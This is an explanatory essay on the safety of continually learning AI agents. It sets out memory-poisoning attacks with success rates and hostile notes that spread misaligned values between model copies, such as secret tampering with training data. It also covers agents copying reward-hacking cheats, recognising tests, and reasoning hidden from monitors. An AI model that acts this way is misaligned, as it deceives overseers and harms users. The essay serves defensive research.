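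Herd has become somewhat more optimistic since 2025 that developers can align models that keep learning, but is still not very optimistic. One reason for caution is that nobody knows how much continual learning would undermine safety methods designed for models that don't change.

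## How can false or harmful memories enter and spread?

Other people and other agents can also put false or harmful information into an agent's memory. If a chat model without memory relies on a false email, the damage usually ends with the session, but an agent with memory may save the claim and act on it for months. Suppose a fraudster posing as the foundry emails the bookkeeping assistant in March to say that the foundry has changed banks, and the assistant adds the new account number to its supplier file. At that point, the model's context includes the outside email that the number came from. When the program loads the supplier file in April, the number appears among dozens of correct facts that the assistant recorded itself.

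One email also gives the fraudster many chances to receive a payment. Suppose the assistant uses the false number in 30% of the sessions in which it pays the foundry, and the sessions are independent. The chance that at least one of six monthly payments goes to the fraudster is then 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%.

The right response depends on how the false memory got there. If the assistant miscopied a number, a later review such as dreaming may find the error by checking the records. If an outsider planted the number, checking the records won't reveal the error because they contain the same false number. An agent might also deliberately write a note to influence later copies of itself, and a copy reviewing the memory may agree with the note and keep it.

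### How often planted memories work

Memory poisoning means planting false content in an agent's memory, and the attacker doesn't need access to the memory itself. In the *Hidden in Memory* experiments (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), the attacker controlled only outside material that the user gave to the assistant, such as a document or web page. The attack worked only if the assistant stored the false memory, a later session retrieved it and the model acted on it.

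Getting a model to store a false memory was often easy. GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of false memories about things like the user's preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64% of these, but only 6.5% of memories meant to change how it used its tools. Later sessions retrieved at least 90% of the stored memories when the topic was related, but at most 18% when it wasn't. A false note about a supplier could therefore go unnoticed in every task that doesn't involve that supplier.

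*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) studied AI office assistants targeted by attackers who could only send emails and calendar invitations. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,227 cases in which false content came from users, tools or other agents.

| Study | Success without a defence | Success with a strong defence | Cost to normal work |
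|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | 41–74% of attacks on conversations about a related topic | Models stored 0–6% of false memories, but up to 65% once the attack adapted | Models still saved what users asked them to save |
| Torres and colleagues | Agents stored about 98% and acted on about 60% | Below 12% on three models, 20% on a fourth | Slightly less accurate answers |
| Gao and colleagues | 63% | 11% | Accuracy without an attack fell from 94.4% to 93.8% |

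The defences look easy to add, but Torres and colleagues didn't test them against attackers who knew about them. Pulipaka and colleagues ran such a test on improved instructions that told the assistant not to form memories from outside content. Kimi K2.6 stored 6% of the false memories with these instructions, and 65% after the attack adapted to them. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stored none in either case, so the result depends heavily on the model.

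Checking each memory when the agent saves it works best if the memory is plainly harmful by itself. In tests by Gao and colleagues, one such check cut the success rate of single false records from 45% to 5%. Other attacks used several records that looked harmless separately but misled the agent when it read them together. The check cut their success rate only from 52% to 23%. For records that mattered only on a particular occasion, the rate fell from 77% to 28%.

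Correct memories offer some protection. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, attacked a medical records agent whose users shared one memory. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 62% of the time when the memory started empty, but only about 7% when it already held a few correct entries, including some about the same patient. The test covered a single pair of patients, so the exact figures mean little. However, *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) suggests that agents that save and retrieve more do better on long tasks but also give attackers more openings.

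### When sessions feed shared weights

If a company trains a shared model on its users' sessions, one person's false content can reach every user. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single user without special access could cause lasting changes to a model through prompts and up or down votes. The changes included invented facts, less secure code and false financial news. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that attackers could gradually shift a model's behaviour this way without breaking into the company.

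It is less clear how well one person could do this to a model with hundreds of millions of users. Ordinary training gives rare records little influence, which helps against a lone attacker. But an attacker can open many accounts, and few sessions with honest users would contradict a false claim about an obscure subject.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that such attacks would also be harder to detect. A company can check a whole dataset at once when a customer uploads it for training, but an attacker could feed the same examples to a continually learning model one at a time. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel also raises the problem of backdoors, behaviours that stay hidden until a particular input triggers them.

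To remove false content from shared weights, the company may have to restore an earlier version and repeat the later training without the bad sessions. If it updated the model every five hours, as Cursor does, and discovered an attack after 30 days, it would already have made 144 updates since the attack.

### Would a harmful value spread by itself?

An agent could also be the source of the harmful content. In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), Alex Mallen argues that some values are especially likely to spread through shared memory:

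1. Copies of a model behave differently in different situations, and a few may come to hold a harmful value.
2. If that value concerns the long-term future, a copy that holds it has a reason to make later copies share it.
3. The copy can do so by writing to the shared memory, so a rare value can become common.
4. Many values of this kind are dangerous, because they also give the AI a reason to seek power.

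In Mallen's example, an AI occasionally notices that it dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does something trivial in response, but once in a while it leaves a prominent note for later copies in a memory that people can't read. If the concern grows strong enough, some later copy might secretly tamper with the training data for future models.

Whether a value becomes more common depends on how many sessions read the note and how many of them pass the value on:

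new holders per holder = sessions that read the note × share that adopt the value and pass it on

A value spreads if each note carrying it produces more than one new holder on average. If 2% of readers adopt the value and pass it on, a note that 20 sessions read produces 0.4 new holders, and the value dies out. If 200 sessions read the note, it produces 4. A single memory shared by every copy of the model is therefore riskier than many small ones, even if each copy is hard to persuade.

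In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) planted an idea in one agent, let that agent exchange messages with another, and then wiped both contexts so that only the agents' files remained. The newly persuaded agents then met others, for up to ten rounds. Some ideas survived the whole chain, so ideas can spread through memory files.

In these experiments, harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and Sonnet 4.6 resisted even instructions planted in its own files. Ideas often changed as agents retold them. For example, a message about American dominance turned into one about the Linux software the agents ran on. Giving agents a short warning about self-spreading ideas stopped the spread almost completely, and warned agents sometimes persuaded others to clean up their files. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". They had tuned the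 messages to spread, so the experiments don't show how often an agent would start spreading such ideas unprompted.

A shared memory could remove one of these limits, because later copies could read the original note instead of a retelling. Agents also passed on instructions to carry out some action more often when the instructions were in the file that loads at the start of every session (55% of the time) than when they were in other files (17%).

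The weakest part of Mallen's argument is the comparison with other values. An AI that wants to influence its successors has a reason to write to them, but every copy also has a reason to save whatever helps with the work, and developers have a reason to keep it. Notes carrying a harmful value have to compete with those useful notes and get past anyone who checks the memory. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* supports Mallen by citing real cases in which chatbot characters that valued their own survival or replication got users to post text that helped others summon the same character. But characters that didn't try to spread would have attracted less notice, so we can't tell from these cases which values spread most. Mallen called the risk speculative and knew of no clear example.

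### Learning to cheat from a teammate

Bad behaviour can also spread when no agent is trying to spread it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. Agents could be honest and either fail the test or report it, or they could cheat by writing code just to satisfy it, which the instructions forbade.

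When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier submissions, each labeled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a controlled comparison, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most experiments, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

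Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. Vaid set one agent in each network to cheat from the start. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Cheating did not increase when the cheater also recommended its method in the team chat. With the recommendation, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 without it. A warning from an honest agent cut the number to 18. For this kind of cheating, a working example mattered more than an agent's wish to influence others. This suggests that harmful shortcuts could spread through shared memory even if Mallen's influence-seeking values never appear.

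The evidence on lasting memory is much weaker. When agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. The models' weights never changed, so the experiments didn't test whether training on accepted cheats would make the habit last.

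A shared library could keep the example available for much longer. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes 100 agents that worked on mathematical proofs. Whenever the grader accepted a submission, the system saved it to a library for all the agents to study. In another case, OpenAI agents picked up exploits from a message board that other agents used. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents would probably have found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged them more than it changed them.

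### Comparing the defences

Recording where each memory came from is useful mainly in combination with other checks. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, favouring memories from reliable sources lowered the overall success of attacks only from 63% to 52%. One version of the defence by Torres and colleagues shows how much depends on the details. It rejects a memory if its risk score reaches 0.6:

risk = how much the type of memory can steer the agent × (1 − reliability of the source)

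An instruction in an untrusted email scores 1.0 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, so the program rejects it. A new contact address from the same sender scores only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, although it could redirect confidential mail. This version still let through 70% to 84% of the planted memories with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A stricter version, which checks directly whether a memory could redirect messages or leak information, let through about 15% on three of the four models.

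Giving each user a separate memory limits how far false content can spread. This would have prevented the attack on the shared medical memory, but it wouldn't protect the bookkeeping assistant from an email sent to its own firm. It also loses the benefits of pooling memories. Mallen suggests a compromise in which groups of copies use several independent memories.

A review before sharing keeps those benefits, but the system has to hide what the reviewer rejects. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it cheated anyway. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and letting honest agents' warnings reach the team before then.

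Expiring memories limits how long a false one can do harm. Sunil and colleagues tried a version in which trust in a memory fades with age, but found the threshold hard to set, because one that was too strict rejected everything and one that was too loose missed subtle attacks. Age also doesn't reliably show whether a memory is true. If notes expired after three months, the assistant would lose January's correct rule about the foundry's invoices in April but keep the false account number from March until June. It would be better to expire notes that nobody has confirmed.

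Rollback can remove false content that got past every other defence, but only if someone discovers it and knows when it arrived. Restoring February's memory would remove the fraudster's account number along with everything useful the assistant had learned since. If each note records its source, the firm can instead delete only the notes that came from the fraudster's email. This gets harder once the assistant has rewritten its files, because it may have copied the false number into a summary that no longer mentions the email. Rollback also can't recover money already sent, so the firm should confirm new bank details by phone before the first payment, whatever is in the assistant's notes.

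## How can a model that keeps changing be tested and overseen?

A company can correct a changed goal or delete a false memory only after somebody notices it, and developers look for dangerous behaviour mainly before release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. Because the weights are frozen, users get the same model that the testers examined, and the results stay valid until the next version. If the model keeps learning after release, it soon differs from the one that was tested, and the results may no longer apply.

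Safety training also relies on the model staying frozen after training. Developers adjust a model's behaviour late in training, and no later training overwrites that work. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the "last-mover advantage" and predicts that continual learning will remove it. Chan also warns in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single static model.

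Text memory does not change the weights that were tested, but it can still change the model's behaviour. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, even notes about harmless programming work weakened an agent's refusals. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) therefore recommends testing the whole system as people use it, including its memory settings, standing instructions and access to information.

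### What goes wrong after the tests

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a programming assistant, CodeBot, that passes its safety tests and then updates its weights for six months based on users' reactions. It might learn how to exploit software flaws from security researchers who have good reasons to discuss them. It might also refuse less often, because many users who object to a refusal have legitimate work to do and are pleased when it complies. Repeating the tests would reveal both changes, unless CodeBot had also learned to recognise tests by their formal, systematic questions and to behave more carefully during them.

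A realistic test also needs a realistic memory, in which the notes are connected. The bookkeeping assistant, for example, might have sent the auditor's ledger late, received a complaint and changed how it schedules its work. To find out how the assistant will behave in June, testers could write 500 notes about an imaginary firm, but Subramani and colleagues doubt that testers can reproduce months of such causes and effects before release. Testing copies of agents already at work would solve this problem, but it would cost more, and the testers would need access to the private records of the firms that use the agents.

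Some developers also try to keep a model ignorant of dangerous subjects by filtering its training text. A frozen model with a search tool may find the missing information, but it can combine only as much as it can handle in one context. An agent that learns for months could build up the knowledge piece by piece. O'Brien and colleagues found filtering to be the strongest current defence against people who retrain open models for harmful purposes. Subramani and colleagues cite this finding but expect filtering to be much less useful for agents that learn on the job, which could also learn how their developer's monitoring works. But if an agent stores what it learns as text, a second filter can check the notes.

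Monitors can also go out of date as the model changes. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues point out in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that developers tune their monitors on the released version. A monitor may then raise alarms about requests the model has since learned to handle, or miss failures that didn't exist at release.

### Comparing three testing schedules

Suppose a model complies with 1% of harmful requests on day 0, and daily training raises that share by 0.1 percentage points a day. The developer considers 5% unacceptable, and the model reaches it on day 40. (The numbers are invented.)

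With quarterly tests, the developer finds the problem on day 90, when the share is already 10%.

Another developer runs a quick check every day, comparing the model's answers to 1,000 everyday questions with those of the last fully tested version. When 15% of the answers differ in substance, the developer runs a full test. If that share grows by one percentage point a day, the full tests fall on days 15, 30 and 45, and the day 45 test finds the problem. A third developer tests every update before releasing it and blocks the day 40 update.

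| Schedule | Full tests until the developer finds the problem | Days in use at 5% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 only | Never found | No limit |
| Every 90 days | 1 | 50 |
| After measured change | 3 | 5 |
| Every update | 40 | 0 |

Testing every update gives the best result here, but it is hard to do well. If a full test takes three days, daily updates have to wait or go out untested. Chance also hides small changes. With 1,000 harmful requests and a true rate of 1%, the measured rate typically varies by about 0.3 percentage points, three times the daily change. A developer who only checked whether today's version was clearly worse than yesterday's could approve every update while the model got steadily worse. The developer has to compare each version with the day 0 version or a fixed limit instead.

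The number of tests also multiplies if each customer's copy learns separately. With 10,000 firms, 40 daily updates to each copy would require 400,000 full tests. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider testing after every change ideal but infeasible for systems that adapt often and differently for each user.

Tests triggered by measured change need far less work, but they depend on measuring the changes that matter. A model might answer everyday questions the same way while its refusals weaken, and a backdoor would affect almost no ordinary answers. A sensible developer would probably add a few harmful requests to the daily check and still run full tests at fixed intervals in case the trigger failed.

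The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests looking inside the model instead. If researchers knew which internal features, say 50 of them, made a model refuse harmful requests, a program could check those features after every batch of updates and perhaps detect a change in them before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods for finding such features assume a fixed model, and the Initiative knew of no mature way to track the features through training.

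### Bounded changes and readable changes

According to Subramani and colleagues, how hard an agent is to oversee depends largely on whether its updates are bounded and readable. Updates are bounded to the extent that they limit how far the agent can move from the version that was tested, and readable to the extent that people can see what the agent has learned.

| | Readable | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|
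| Bounded | A short file of notes beside frozen weights | A small adapter that the developer can remove |
| Unbounded | An agent that freely rewrites its instructions, tools and surrounding program | Repeated training of all the weights, with no limit on the total change |

If the bookkeeping assistant changes only through a short notes file, the firm can read the changes and delete them. It can do neither after six months of unrestricted training. Half a million tokens of notes fall between these cases, because people could read them in principle, but in practice another model would have to.

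A limit on the size of an update doesn't necessarily limit its effect, as Fan and colleagues found when a model improved markedly by changing a single type of setting in its own weights. A developer could instead limit the change in behaviour, using the measure of divergence from context distillation:

average *D*( *p*_tested(answer | question) ‖ *p*_now(answer | question) ) ≤ *ε*

Here *p*_tested and *p*_now are the probabilities that the tested and current versions give to each answer, and *ε* is the largest average difference the developer allows. This limit can also miss an important change. If the model changes completely on one question in 1,000, with a divergence of 5, the average rises by only 0.005, even if that question is whether to help with a cyberattack.

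### Why a memory without text would weaken monitoring

Current models often reason in text before they answer, and developers use other models to check that text for signs of deception or cheating. The check is imperfect because a model can leave things out of its written reasoning, but it does have to use text to carry out a long chain of reasoning.

A model with 60 layers can carry out at most about 60 steps in a row to produce one token. Later tokens can look up stored keys and values, but each layer reads only what the same layer stored, so a result from the last layer can't return to the first this way. To build on that result, the model has to write a token and read it back.

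Now suppose the model could save the last layer's result in a memory and load it into the first layer without writing anything. After 100 repetitions, it could have reasoned through 6,000 steps that no monitor had seen. If it could repeat this indefinitely, the hidden reasoning would have no limit, and Subramani and colleagues conclude that developers might no longer be able to rely on monitoring what a model writes. Text notes don't create this problem, because Claude Code has to write a note and call a tool to save it, and a monitor can see both steps.

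An unreadable memory would also make it harder to use one copy of a model to monitor another. The two copies could use a shared memory to coordinate, but without access to the memory, the monitor would know less than the agent it was checking. The developer could instead use a weaker, frozen model that it trusts as the monitor, but then the agent must not learn from the monitor's verdicts, or its training will teach it to evade the monitor.

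### What overseers gain from memory

Readable memory also helps with safety. A monitor that sees only the bookkeeping assistant's latest reasoning may not be able to tell why the assistant paid an unusual invoice. If the monitor can also read the assistant's notes, it can find the entry that lists the supplier as approved by the director in March, and check whether that is true.

A record of past actions can improve the agent's own reports too. Subramani and colleagues mention that OpenAI, at least, removes a model's reasoning from the context after it answers, and a program may cut off other parts of a long context. If someone later asks the model to admit to any misconduct, it may no longer have the relevant information. An agent with a detailed record could give a better account of what it did and why, if it is honest.

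One reader of their essay suggested that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal its values better than its answers do, because the choice is harder to fake. That seems plausible if the agent doesn't know anyone reads its notes, but less so if it knows.

### Safeguards, and which ones exist

Companies already use some safeguards for text memory, while most proposals for changing weights are untested.

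| Safeguard | Where it stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Updates kept in text | Standard for memory in products |
| Saved versions | In use, for example in Anthropic's dreaming |
| Tests before an update goes out | In use at Cursor, mainly to catch serious loss of ability |
| Limits on change | Claude Code limits how much of its main memory file it loads at the start; limits on drift in the weights are proposals |
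| Separate parts of the model for safety and for learning | Proposed |
| Evaluation of whole trajectories | Narrow tests exist for long contexts and text memory; general methods are proposals |

Subramani and colleagues propose a safeguard for agents that learn from every session. The program could hold back each update until a monitor approved the output it came from, so the agent would never learn from rejected work. They don't expect this to reduce the agent's abilities much.

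A trajectory is the path a system's behaviour takes as it learns. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying many such paths before release:

1. Evaluators put copies of the system through long series of sessions, some with fixed tasks and some with simulated users who react to what it does.
2. The system learns from the feedback as it would in real use.
3. At regular intervals, the evaluators switch learning off and test its abilities and behaviour. Because learning is off, the system can't learn from the tests.
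4. They use the results to train a second program, called a predictive monitor, to forecast how the system will change from its current state and the inputs it is about to receive.

After release, the monitor could pause learning or restore an earlier version if it predicted dangerous behaviour or if its forecasts became too uncertain.

The forecasts may be impossible beyond a short period, as they are for the weather. Suppose two copies of an agent differ by 0.1% in some respect, and the difference doubles every ten updates. After 100 updates, it has grown about a thousandfold, to roughly 100%. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only another 100 updates, or about three months if the agent updates daily.

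A system might also settle into one of several stable patterns depending on its early experience. Even if every simulated bookkeeping assistant became careful, an untested sequence of events might make one careless, and an attacker could search for that sequence. Testing can therefore prove that a problem exists, but it can't rule one out, however many runs go well. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest designing updates that shrink differences between copies. How often either problem occurs in language models is still unknown, and they recommend starting with today's systems to find out.

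### What the EU AI Act requires

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that continual learning could undermine regulation that focuses on the model, because a model that was safe at release could become unsafe through an attack or by accidentally unlearning its safety training. The EU AI Act mentions systems that keep learning only in its rules for high-risk uses, which would cover an agent that assessed people's creditworthiness but probably not the bookkeeping assistant.

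In a feedback loop, a system's outputs influence what it learns from next. For example, a credit agent that wrongly rejects applicants from one district never sees them repay a loan, so it has no evidence that it was wrong. *Article 15*, on the European Commission's website, requires developers to eliminate the risk of biased outputs feeding back in this way, or reduce it as far as possible. It also calls for measures against poisoned training data where appropriate.

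Under Article 43, a system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) explains that this is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The law then treats the result as a new system. Changes that the provider planned, documented and had assessed in advance are not substantial modifications.

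A bank could therefore state that its credit agent retrains every month on repayment records and that its error rates will stay within certain limits. *Update Opacity* (2026) calls this range of permitted changes an "update envelope". An envelope suits a narrow system better than a general agent, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent will learn from six months of office work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that if the provider did not foresee and test continuous learning, any resulting change in behaviour might require a new assessment.

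*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) proposes a way to satisfy these rules in credit decisions. The agent can learn only through changes to the software around the model, and each change has a version number, a test and a record. The paper also points out that US supervisors have no template for controlling changes in agents.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment set a later date, 2 August 2028, for high-risk AI in products with their own safety laws.

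### When does an updated model become a new one?

Patel argues in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that governments shouldn't commit to a safety regime now, because nobody knows what the technology will look like even in a year. Many proposals rely on checks between training and release, and he expects that point to become meaningless once a model learns every day from millions of sessions. If governments want to inspect developers, he would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections. In the example above, a monthly inspection would have found the problem on day 60, 20 days after it began.

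Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for legislation soon. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and how fast the industry advances. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei argues against relying on voluntary measures because a single careless company could endanger the public.

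*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench ineffective rules and waiting can leave society exposed. The paper supports the approach in California's SB 53, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices, government bodies check their claims, and the evidence informs later rules.

Patel's objection is strongest against rules that apply to each "new model". If every daily update counted as one, a company would need 365 risk assessments a year. If updates didn't count, a company could avoid assessments by never announcing a new model. A daily update that raised some measure of ability by 0.2% would seem trivial, but a year of them would roughly double that measure.

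Waiting periods have the same difficulty. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research to improve future models, and Amodei suggests that the law might require 60 to 90 days for much more capable ones. If the 14-day rule applied to every update, only a saved version at least two weeks old could do such research, without anything learned since it was saved. The added safety might justify that restriction, but the rule would exclude AI researchers that learn continually from their own experiments.

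Some of Amodei's other proposals don't depend on a model having distinct versions. For example, evaluators with roughly the same access as employees could follow a model's updates as they happen. This would matter most if companies keep agents with unbounded updates for internal use and release only tested snapshots to the public, which Subramani and colleagues think is plausible.

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, proposes rules that come closer to what daily updates would need. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, even if they had released nothing, and test results whenever they released a model "materially more capable" than any of their earlier releases. But with daily updates, each version would count as a release, and none might be materially more capable than the one before it, so the requirement to publish test results might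 never apply. The rule would work better if developers had to compare each version with the last one that was fully assessed. Small improvements would then add up until they triggered a new assessment, and regular inspections could find dangerous changes that the comparison had missed.
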